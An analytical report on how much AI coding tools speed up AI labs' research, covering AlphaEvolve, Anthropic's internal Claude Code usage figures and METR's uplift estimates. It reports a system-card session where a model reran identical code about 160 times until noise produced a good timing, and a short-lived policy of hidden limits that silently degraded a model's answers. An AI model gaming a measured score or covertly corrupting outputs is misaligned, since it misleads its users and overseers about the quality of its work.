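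The engineering time saved may matter more. Google DeepMind reported that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now took days of automated experiments. Teams will therefore try to optimise kernels that were never worth weeks of an expert's time. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

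### What followed

A year later, AlphaEvolve was a regular tool at Google. Engineers used it to help design the company's next generation of AI chips, and one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs went into the silicon, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days it found better policies for managing a cache, a small store of data that a computer can reach quickly, work that had previously taken people months. It also cut the extra writing of data in Spanner, one of Google's databases, by 20%. Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% reduction from 2025 is still the only effect on training time it has published.

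Other researchers have since built similar systems and applied them to the calculations that AI models use most. In *AVO* (2026), an agent worked for seven days without human help on the attention kernel, a central calculation in language models. It explored more than 500 directions and produced 40 versions. The best version ran up to 3.5% faster than Nvidia's expert-written library and up to 10.5% faster than a leading open alternative.

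Two more recent experiments come close to testing whether the coding skill that labs sell is the skill they need themselves. *ForgeKernel* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5, a model that anyone can buy, in a system that repeatedly rewrites a kernel, starting each attempt from the previous result. In one case a single coding agent worked for about 24 hours on each generation. The system improved on expert-written libraries for two generations of Nvidia chips. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), coding agents used on their own improved quickly at first and then got stuck well below expert-written kernels. They did better with a supervising agent that rearranged the team whenever progress stalled, and with a larger budget the team beat a production kernel by an average factor of 1.21 across 47 workloads. The researchers ran each main setting only twice. Together, the experiments suggest that commercial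 coding models can do this part of a lab's work if someone builds the right system around them.

### AlphaEvolve as a product

Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 and opened it to all cloud customers on 9 July 2026. Customers supply a starting program and an evaluator, which can run on their own machines (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). AlphaEvolve sends back candidate programs, and the evaluator returns their scores.

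The announcement names sixteen users, and many of them are not software companies. FM Logistic shortened its warehouse routes by 10.4%. Coolblue, an online retailer, cut the error in its demand forecasts by more than 5%. Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve for a purpose much closer to Google's own. The system explored nearly 6,000 candidate programs over three weeks and doubled the training speed of one of Klarna's largest AI models.

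InfoQ (2026) noted that the announcement gave no price and that all the results came from Google or its customers, with no independent tests. It also pointed out that every example had a number to improve, such as distance, forecast error or speed. The system cannot be used for code whose quality depends on human judgement.

That condition also limits how much of AI research the system could take over. A kernel's speed is easy to measure, but writing a program that scores whether an idea deserves a month of a lab's computing power is much harder. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months working out the hidden constraints and the scores that would guide the system toward valid solutions. The engineer in the earlier example therefore still uses research taste when she decides what the evaluator should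 reward.

### Research without coding customers

Google used AlphaEvolve itself well before selling it. By May 2025, AlphaEvolve's data-centre scheduling rule had been running for over a year, so it was in use at least two years before the product's general release. Coding customers were not an important source of funding for that work.

Google can afford to work this way because its other businesses are large and growing. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 24% from a year earlier (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Search revenue rose 17%, YouTube advertising 13% and cloud revenue 82%. Some of the cloud growth depends on AI customers, some of whom write software. Google also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud marketplace, so part of its cloud income may come from people using Claude to code. But Google would still have its advertising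 revenue if all those customers left.

The overlap is therefore one way for a lab to speed up its research, but not a necessary one. Google's example weakens the reassurance offered by the slow-diffusion view, because search advertising pays for AI research whether or not the advertisers have changed how they work. A lab without a business of that kind has to find customers or investors.

The size of Google's research speed-up is less certain than the source of its research funding. Google's published gains from AlphaEvolve are savings on particular tasks, and nobody outside the company can convert these, or its figures on code, into an overall research speed-up. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and engineers reviewed it. Google's chief executive, Sundar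 Pichai, also said that agents and engineers had completed one complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) called such comparisons close to impossible to check. A migration is also an unusually favourable case, because the old program shows what the new one should do.

The companies' statements for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* are broader but no more precise. Google said it used AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas. OpenAI said AI assisted practically every part of the company, with agents helping to train, evaluate and secure its future models. Both had made AI a routine part of research, though OpenAI's income then still came mostly from consumers and Google's largely from advertising.

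A lab with enough money from other sources could also use a rival's coding agents for its own research, paying for them like any other software company, but it would depend on the rival's willingness to sell. The Decoder, citing Business Insider, reports that some Google DeepMind employees may use Claude Code.

Coding customers may still provide useful feedback that advertising cannot. Sacra argues that constant feedback from the many developers who use Claude Code helped Anthropic improve the product quickly. Google can get some of the same feedback from its own engineers, who review AI-written code and see where it goes wrong.

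## How Anthropic uses its own coding product

Anthropic has published data on how customers use Claude Code and on how its own engineers and researchers use it. Comparing the two is the most direct way to check whether customers and researchers need the same skill from the model, at least for writing code or running an experiment that someone has already designed.

### Customer tasks and lab tasks

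Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to sort about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which some 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. Of these sessions, 26% were mainly for fixing something broken, 25% for building something new, and 17% for operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it. Another 14% were for planning changes or working out how existing code behaved, 13% for analysing data or writing documents, and 5% for testing code or directing other agents. The sample leaves out automated sessions, which are a substantial share of use.

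*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and on 200,000 of its staff's Claude Code sessions. The most common uses were building new features, debugging and understanding code. These were much the same as customers' uses, but the code served a different purpose. On the pre-training team, which works on the first stage of training a model, 55% of sessions went to new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments.

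The table pairs some ordinary commercial tasks with their counterparts at a lab.

| Task | For a paying customer | For a lab engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a fault | An online shop's payment page rejects some cards | A software upgrade crashes thousands of training runs |
| Moving to a new system | A bank transfers its records to a different database | A team rewrites its kernels for another maker's chips |
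| Testing | A team checks that an update hasn't broken its app | A team checks that a faster kernel still gives correct answers |
| Writing something new | A script collects last month's sales figures | A script trains a small model with ten different settings |

Two of the lab tasks come from Anthropic. A routine upgrade there began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the machines. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crash, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two to three days the company would normally expect. The method isn't specific to AI research, and a programmer would look for the fault in the payment page the same way.

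The other is the move to new chips. Anthropic began using AMD processors in 2026, and each type of chip needs its own software. In a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown said that such a move used to take dozens of engineers months. This time Anthropic gave the job to its model Claude Mythos, which had Claude running on the AMD chips in three days and wrote or adapted almost all the kernels. Like the bank's project, this was a migration, which is a favourable case for an agent.

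General abilities such as reading unfamiliar code, isolating a fault, and changing a program until it passes a check carry over well from customers' software to AI research. Knowledge of a particular organisation's systems doesn't, so whatever Claude learns about a bank's database is no help to a lab. Anthropic's staff described a "cold start problem", meaning that an engineer knows a great deal about the team's code that Claude doesn't, and explaining it can take longer than doing the job. Customers have the same problem with their own code.

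Mistakes are also harder to notice in a lab. A broken payment page fails in front of a customer, but a training run with a slight error in its data can finish normally and produce a slightly worse model. Finding the error may require another run that occupies the chips for another week. An agent that works by trying things and seeing whether they fail will be less useful and more expensive there.

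Both customers and Anthropic's staff make most of the decisions about what to do and leave most of the execution to Claude. In the typical customer session, the user made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry them out. Anthropic's staff likewise kept high-level design for themselves, along with choices that depended on "taste".

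Results still depend heavily on how well the user knows the task. Among sessions with similar kinds and values of work, 15% ended in verified success when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 28% to 33% when the user had at least intermediate knowledge. Verified success means there was evidence such as passing tests. Being a programmer mattered less, since people in other professions came within a few percentage points of software workers when they wrote code. A lab's staff understand its problems unusually well, so the lab may get more from the same agent than most customers do.

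Customers' work also became more like a lab's over the seven months. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and data analysis and writing together rose from about 10% to 20%. Much of carrying out a specified experiment is running a program on remote machines and analysing its output. The published figures combine data analysis with writing, such as business documents, so it is unclear how much of that increase resembles experimental work.

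### The code that Claude writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark published in June 2026, is the most detailed account of how the coding product has affected the company's own work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, pointed out that the company had filed confidential papers for its stock market listing a week earlier, and that some observers suspected it of stirring up investor excitement. But Favaro and Clark attach important caveats to most of their figures.

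Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into the shared code its systems run on in May 2026. Before Claude Code was released as a research preview in February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. The company counts only the merged lines it can trace to Claude, so it misses some that Claude wrote. The remaining lines include code that other programs generated automatically, so people typed less than 20%.

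The 80% figure is a better guide to Anthropic's finished software than to its experiments, because it leaves out scripts and experimental code that nobody merges, which are a large part of what a researcher writes. Claude's share of this unmerged code may be higher, because staff were especially willing to hand over code whose quality didn't matter. One told the 2025 interviewers that "throwaway" debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude".

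By October, the figure from the prospectus was 90%, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The apparent rise of ten points in five months could come from better models, a wider definition, or both. Anthropic's leaders were already giving estimates of 90% or more before June, and those included scripts and experimental code.

The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure how much faster engineers work. If Claude wrote every line but engineers spent as long checking the code as they used to spend typing it, the share would be 100% with no gain in speed. The amount of code per engineer therefore matters more. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024.

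Anthropic gives two baselines for this figure. The opening of the June account compares 2026 with the period "from 2021-2025", and the detailed discussion compares it with 2024. Nolan's article uses "before 2025", which amounts to the same thing as 2024 because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. Including 2025 would make a difference, because output began to climb that year. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in each of the first four years and 200 in 2025, the five-year average would be 120 lines, and eight times that is 960 rather than 800. "2021-2025" most likely means up to the start of 2025, but including 2025 would raise the result by a fifth in this example. The opening also refers to what engineers ship "on average", while the later passage refers to the "typical" engineer. The average can be well above the typical engineer's output if a few engineers produce enormous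 amounts.

Combining the two code figures gives a rough check. If output is eight times the 2024 level and up to 20% of it is not Claude's, the part that isn't Claude's is as much as 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who direct agents all day are unlikely to also type 60% more than they used to. If they type no more than in 2024, their share is at most one eighth and Claude's is at least 87.5%. This assumes that the typical engineer's increase holds for the whole company, but it suggests that the 80% figure was too low and that the 90% figure is plausible.

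Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Agents can write long programs where a person would have written short ones. Many of the company's staff judged Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but nobody was going to spend that long on it, so the fixes made the service more reliable without saving Anthropic four years of work.

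That example also shows a problem for the overlap argument. The eightfold figure covers engineers across the company, including those who maintain the service that customers pay for, so an increase in product code would raise it even if the code for training and experiments had not changed. METR has tried to answer the separate question of how much faster research goes as a result.

People have to review all this code, which has created a new delay. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. In a test on the company's past code, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat website. It would have missed the rest, which is a reason to keep human reviewers even if they slow things down.

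### The staff poll

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, its newest model, as they would have with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This comes closer than lines of code to measuring researcher uplift, because it covers researchers' output as a whole. The question also tries to exclude the extra work that inflates the code figures. In the 2025 survey, staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened without it.

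Fourfold output is a strong claim, because faster coding alone could produce it only if coding had been at least three quarters of the job. By Amdahl's law, a researcher who spends half her week on code would not quite double her output, however fast the coding became. So either Claude was also speeding up much of the reading, analysis, planning and discussion, or these researchers spent far more than half their time on code, or they were thinking mainly of the tasks where Claude helps.

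Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and that METR found developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

In Anthropic's earlier survey, from August 2025, staff reported a much smaller productivity gain of 50% and said they used Claude in 59% of their work. Company records give some support to the productivity figure, since the number of changes each engineer merged per day rose by 67% when the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. The survey had weaknesses that could affect the later poll too. People who were enthusiastic about Claude may have been more likely to reply, and employees were rating their employer's product without anonymity. Some respondents said they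 spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code.

The rise from 1.5 to 4 in seven months can't all be due to better models, since the two surveys asked different groups different questions. But the models did improve greatly over those months, and the direction of change is more believable than either number.

### Open-ended tasks and a repeated speed test

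Anthropic also has a Claude model read its staff's Claude Code sessions and judge whether the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. These tasks include the crashed training jobs, so the measure covers work that a lab cares about.

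One model's judgment of another model's work is weak evidence, though, especially when both come from the same company. A judge that reads only the session will also miss a fault that appears a month later. The result depends heavily on what counts as success. In the customer study, software workers who wrote code achieved verified success in 34% of sessions and at least partial success in 89%. Anthropic's 76% comes from a third test.

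The mix of tasks can also change from month to month. Engineers who learn what Claude is good at will give it more of those tasks, which raises the success rate even if the model hasn't changed. Engineers who come to trust it may instead give it harder problems, which lowers the rate. The rate covers only the tasks that engineers chose to hand over, which aren't a random sample of their work. In the 2025 survey, more than half of the staff said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

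A repeated experiment avoids some of these problems. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make the same program for training a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model works in a loop much like AlphaEvolve's. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

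If the original program takes 100 minutes, the 2025 model's version would take about 33 minutes, the skilled person's 25, and the 2026 model's just under 2. The original code left plenty of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against reading these gains as real speed-ups in training. At Google, for example, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. The human figure reflects a working day or less of one person's effort, and a team with a month would surely do better.

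The test is still the best of Anthropic's measures of skill. Every model starts from the same code, a computer measures the result, and nobody has to estimate how much time they saved. It is also a small version of a real research task, in which a person sets the goal and the scoring and the model looks for changes that raise the score. Commercial coding agents have since improved expert-written kernels for Nvidia's chips, as ForgeKernel showed, so the skill is not confined to easy programs. The claim that labs need what their customers buy is well supported for code and for specified experiments with a clear score.

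Humans still make some decisions, such as which problems to work on, and these may be the ones that matter most. Favaro and Clark reply that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, they say, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is now good at that kind of work. They admit that Claude is still much weaker at choosing goals, although Anthropic's early tests of its research judgment show improvement.

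Their reply depends on how much of research is fixing and retrying. Anthropic's experience gives some reason for doubt. Favaro and Clark write that capable models have led staff to produce far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. Someone has to choose among them, and that choice becomes harder to avoid as projects become easier to carry out.

### "Closing the loop" as a business plan

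Favaro and Clark divide AI development at Anthropic into stages. At first, people wrote all the code on their laptops. Then they copied snippets from chatbots, and after that agents began to edit whole files. Now agents run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. In the final stage, "closing the loop", which has no date, agents would build and train new models, and each version of Claude could improve the next.

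Mowshowitz found this plan at the core of the prospectus, and Brown's presentation to investors explains the reasoning behind it. Anthropic counts its computing power as the number of chips multiplied by what it calls compute multipliers, which are discoveries that let it train an equally good model with less computation. With a multiplier of 4, a model that once needed 100 units of computing now needs 25. The company can save the other 75, or use all 100 to train a model that would once have needed 400. Multipliers also multiply one another, so a second multiplier of 2 would bring the total to 8. Brown expects that Claude will eventually find multipliers by itself, and that they will then come faster and faster.

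Under this plan, Anthropic buys chips with the income from Claude's coding ability, and the same ability helps its researchers get more from each chip. If revenue doubled the number of chips and better methods doubled what each could do, the company would have four times the effective computing power. The AMD project is a small example of both effects, since Claude's work on the kernels gave Anthropic another kind of chip for training models and serving customers.

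Anthropic also tells investors in its prospectus that the building blocks on its developer platform "are the same ones we use to build our own applications", as Rijo reported, though this statement covers applications and not research. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before customers did. A lab that tries its newest models on its own research first may be using models some months ahead of those it sells.

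These claims come from a company that was selling shares, and they are partly a prediction. Anthropic says that AI cannot yet build its own successor and may never do so. The plan is good evidence of where the company intends to put its effort and money. Whether income and research will reinforce each other as Brown describes depends on how quickly new multipliers continue to appear.

When Anthropic sells its research tool, competitors can buy it too. In June 2026, the company introduced hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 that would make the model less effective for people building frontier language models, for instance on training infrastructure or chip design. It explained that recent models could speed up their own development. Anthropic already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, and the limits were meant to hinder those who ignored the rule. Willison, who quotes the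 document announcing the limits, said he was not at all keen on a model that silently corrupts its answers to protect Anthropic's goals. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objected that Anthropic was allowing itself to use the best model for frontier research while obstructing everyone else.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. So almost no customers pay for Claude to do the most specialised part of a lab's work. They pay for general software skill, which the lab applies to problems its customers rarely have. The estimate doesn't include the ordinary debugging and scripting that a rival lab might do with Claude, which looks like any other customer's. Anthropic abandoned the policy after an outcry from researchers.

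## From eight times the code to faster research: METR's estimate

An Anthropic engineer now merges about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but that figure alone isn't enough to tell how much faster the company's research goes. In July 2026 Kwa tried to estimate the research speedup from it. He concluded that coding agents had probably more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, with a best guess of about 2.5 times. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no other person did. The calculation is short, and readers can change any assumption they doubt and see how much the answer changes.

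### A formula for researcher uplift

Kwa's model treats research as the product of two ingredients, code and everything else. Everything else covers reading, planning, discussion and analysis. He combines them with the Cobb-Douglas function, the simplest one economists use for the purpose:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent on code before AI. Suppose AI multiplies the amount of code by M and people do as much of everything else as before. Divide the new output by the old, and the second term cancels. Researcher uplift, U, is then

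U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The researcher in the earlier example also spent half her week on code, but her uplift could never reach 2, however fast the AI became. This is because under Amdahl's law she writes the same programs in less time and has no use for more. In the Cobb-Douglas version, she still codes for 20 hours a week, produces eight times as much code, and substitutes some of the extra code for other effort. Each addition helps less than the one before, so doubling her code raises her output by only 41%.

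The uplift estimate depends heavily on β, the share of their time researchers used to spend on code. Kwa chose a half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he admits to substantial uncertainty. With eight times the code, uplift is 8^β, which is 2 if β is a third and 4 if it is two thirds. His claim that uplift exceeds 2 therefore holds only if coding took more than a third of researchers' time. That is a safe assumption for engineers, but less safe for scientists who spend most of their time reading results and arguing about them.

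The formula also assumes that AI doesn't speed up the other half of the job, which is surely too pessimistic. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, uplift would be 3.2. If it made it twice as fast, uplift would be 4, the median answer in Anthropic's staff poll.

### Why the elasticity barely matters

Cobb-Douglas fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1, and nobody knows the true value for AI research. Kwa therefore tried a more general function that allows any elasticity, which he writes as σ. With g for coding uplift, the formula for a researcher who divides her time as well as possible is

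U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

If σ = 2, which makes code a good substitute for other work, and g = 4.8, then U = 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.5 = 2.9.

Anthropic published M, the rise in code, but not g, the rise in code per hour. The two differ whenever people change the share of their week they spend coding. A second formula, M = g^σ / U^(σ−1), connects them. In the example, 4.8 squared divided by 2.9 is about 8, as expected. Solving both formulas for M = 8 gives the following results for a 40-hour week.

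| Elasticity (σ) | Coding uplift needed (g) | Hours a week now spent on code | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 7 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 33 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 38 | 3.07 |

The gain to research is much the same whether σ is low or high. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so people move hours from coding to other work. They could only have produced eight times the code in the remaining hours if AI had made them extraordinarily fast at coding. When σ is high, they spend nearly the whole week on code, so eight times the code means AI made each hour of coding only four or five times as productive.

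This is partly luck, because Kwa shows that small changes in σ have almost no effect when M is about 7.4 (e²), which is close to 8. The choice of σ matters more as code output grows. If output had risen 64-fold, the same formulas would put U at 3.8 for an elasticity of 0.5 and at 17 for an elasticity of 2. Fitting an exponential trend to Anthropic's figures, as Kwa does, suggests that code output had already passed ten times the old level by the end of June, so the estimate will become less dependable with each new figure.

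### Why fixed proportions cannot explain the code

If the elasticity is zero, whichever is scarcer, code or other work, limits research output. Suppose our researcher's 20 hours of coding supported exactly 20 hours of other work, and AI now writes code instantly. She can spend all 40 hours on other work, which doubles that work and the code it needs. Useful code output can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − β), or 2, so an eightfold rise is impossible.

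Kwa takes this as evidence against strict bottlenecks within the researcher's job. He also doubts any elasticity below 0.5, because it would mean that AI had made Anthropic's staff more than 23 times faster at writing code and that they now spend less than 17% of their time coding. Data on how Anthropic's staff spend their time would test this directly.

Someone who still believes in strict bottlenecks can defend that view only by arguing that most of the new code isn't useful. Under fixed proportions, at least three quarters of an eightfold output would have to be surplus. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how useful the extra code is.

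### Discounting the extra code

METR's early-2025 trial gives a rough idea of how much wordier AI's code is than people's. The ten developers who finished tasks both with and without AI wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it, though the data are compatible with ratios from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise in code, which lowers U to 2.1. U would be 2.6 at the low end of the range and 1.8 at the high end.

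Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. He says the newer models are not much wordier than those they replaced. If the whole of the first 2.5-fold rise were padding and the models had become no wordier since, a 3.2-fold rise would remain, and U would be 1.8.

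AI also helps more with some code than with other code. Kwa tried splitting the work into low-stakes code, such as a quick script, and high-stakes code, such as the program for a large training run, where AI helps far less. If the two took equal time before AI, an eightfold rise in lines implies that AI speeds up low-stakes code about 23 times and high-stakes code about 2.8 times. The eightfold rise in lines is then equivalent to only about a sixfold rise in code, and U is 2.5. Across the mixes he considers plausible, U ranges from 2.33 to 2.66, or from 1.84 to 2.08 if the correction for wordiness is also applied.

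The right discount is harder to estimate for code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, because its value is hard to measure. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for a single check. He argues that such code must have some value. If a program takes an hour to write with AI and would have taken 25 hours by hand, a sensible person writes it only if it is worth an hour of their time, so it must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as ordinary code of the same size. That minimum is very low, so researchers could produce a lot of such code without advancing their research much.

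Coding agents can themselves run experiments of little value. A system card is the document a lab publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes a session in which the model was trying to make a program faster. The model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code, until random variation produced a good running time.

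The argument about the floor assumes that people divide their hours sensibly, which they may not. Many programmers find directing agents more fun than writing code or reading papers, so they do more of it. Suppose our researcher increases her coding from 20 hours a week to 25 and still produces eight times the code. Her other work shrinks by a quarter, and U is the square root of 8 × 0.75, or about 2.4. If coding takes 30 hours, her other work halves and U is exactly 2. Anthropic's count of lines would be the same in every case. Kwa expects this distortion to worsen as the tools improve, whereas wordiness should stay roughly constant.

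These discounts compound, which is the main source of disagreement within METR. Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, agreed that a doubling for a single researcher was plausible but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much based on one measure. Rush pointed out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of what remains is nearly worthless, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. U is then 1.6, and the argument that uplift must exceed 2 "falls apart". He was also more worried than Kwa about whose code the figure covers, since Anthropic counts everyone who merges code, not only researchers.

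Rush's numbers are guesses, but nothing Anthropic has published rules them out. An uplift between 1.6 and 2.8 seems a fair reading of the code figures. METR (2026) is more cautious, writing in a separate July note that code production "is difficult to map to productivity in R&D".

### From uplift to faster research

Researchers who get more done still need chips to test their ideas. Kwa borrows a formula for this from Ryan Greenblatt, who set it out in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026 by an AI safety research group:

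research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

If both double, research goes twice as fast. If only the researchers speed up, the second term is 1 and the gain is smaller. The table converts the estimates above.

| How the eightfold rise is read | Real rise in code | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| At face value | 8 | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| Corrected for wordiness | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
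| Rush's discounts | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Even at face value, eight times the code makes research less than twice as fast. By the same calculation, each further doubling of useful code would speed up research by about 21%.

Holding compute fixed is the right way to isolate AI's contribution, but Kwa notes that labs' compute is tripling every year. By this formula, that growth multiplies the pace of research by about 1.6 annually before any help from AI. In his example, a lab's compute grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. Its research would run about five times faster, with AI contributing a factor of only about two. How far faster researchers could make up for a shortage of chips is disputed, and the values 0.55 and 0.45 reflect a middle position.

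### How much uplift would double the pace

A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, roughly by compressing two years of it into one. Anthropic counts only the acceleration that AI causes. Estimates of the researcher uplift needed to reach the threshold vary widely.

By the formula above, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times faster to double AI progress, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. Kwa thinks that would basically require AI to automate more than 90% of coding. Greenblatt estimates that researchers would have to work about 5 times faster. He uses the same exponents but attributes only two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms. The other third comes from bigger training runs, which faster researchers don't make any bigger. Doubling total progress therefore requires algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times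 faster, which means researchers working 5.3 times faster. By his reading, the published model of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would require them to work about 8 times faster.

Anthropic put the figure far higher in its April system card, writing that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the fourfold gain its staff reported, or about 40-fold. Earlier in the card, it warned that it does not equate doubling headcount, or code per person, with doubling progress.

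If Anthropic's calculation has the same form as Greenblatt's, an uplift of 40 implies an exponent on labour of about 0.25 instead of 0.55, so people would matter much less to progress and chips much more. Greenblatt said he was very skeptical of the claim and asked the company to publish its model or let outsiders review it. He also allowed that Anthropic might have meant, more loosely, that respondents to its survey would report an uplift of 40 by the time progress doubled, because the survey mostly captures impressions.

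He also thinks labour exponents of 0.7 or 0.3 are somewhat plausible, which would change his answer from 5.3 to 3.7 or 21. The disagreement is about how much research depends on compute, so counting lines of code more carefully will not settle it.

For Anthropic, Kwa's face-value uplift of 2.83 would have to rise by only about a quarter to reach 3.5, but about fourteenfold to reach 40. A lab could be one model release away from a threshold of 3.5, but it could automate nearly all of its programming without coming near a threshold of 40.

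### Looking for the speed-up directly

Anthropic also checks by measuring how fast its models improve. It combines scores from hundreds of tests into a single index and compares the recent rate of improvement with an earlier one. At Mythos Preview, the rate rose to between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the earlier period ends.

Anthropic attributed this to human research, though on its face it could be the doubling. The company interviewed the people responsible, who said that the AI models then available had given them no significant help. It acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details of the advance are sensitive. Anthropic also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than people had thought, and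 in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Another of Anthropic's arguments is weaker. The company pointed out that earlier models had helped to build Mythos Preview, so even if AI had caused the bend, Mythos Preview would not be responsible. Redwood Research objected that this seems backward, since if weaker models could speed up research that much, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

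The next model, Mythos 5, released in June, was a better test. A self-reinforcing speed-up should have lifted it further above the old trend than Mythos Preview. It scored 161 on the index against Mythos Preview's 159, which put it above the trend by about the same margin. In the June system card, Anthropic concluded that AI was meaningfully accelerating its work, but that the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling and the gains were in carrying out engineering, not in research judgment. Some of the measures behind that conclusion are not public.

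The company's later statements are consistent with this. Its August risk report described its research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In September Anthropic again reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI. In a section of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here", Mowshowitz (2026) was unpersuaded by how the November system card handled this threshold.

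Anthropic gave METR access to internal information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a closer look than any other outsider has had. METR could freely publish its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible reading, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. So the redacted evidence might narrow the range of estimates without settling the question.

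Models have also improved since the spring figures that Kwa used. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks whose results are easy to check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### What developers feel and what trials measure

The staff poll, the lines of code and most of the arguments so far come from people who believe that AI has made them faster. METR is one of the few organisations to have tested that belief with experiments.

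In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks from their own projects. It then decided at random whether each developer could use AI on each task, and compared how long the tasks took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, though the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

Kwa thinks that some of the slowdown came from inexperience with AI, which no longer applies at Anthropic, and the tools have improved a lot since. But people's self-reports can still overestimate how much AI helps them. If Anthropic's staff overestimated AI's effect by the same ratio in March 2026, their fourfold estimate would fall to about 2.7. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio, but the result is close to what the code figures suggest.

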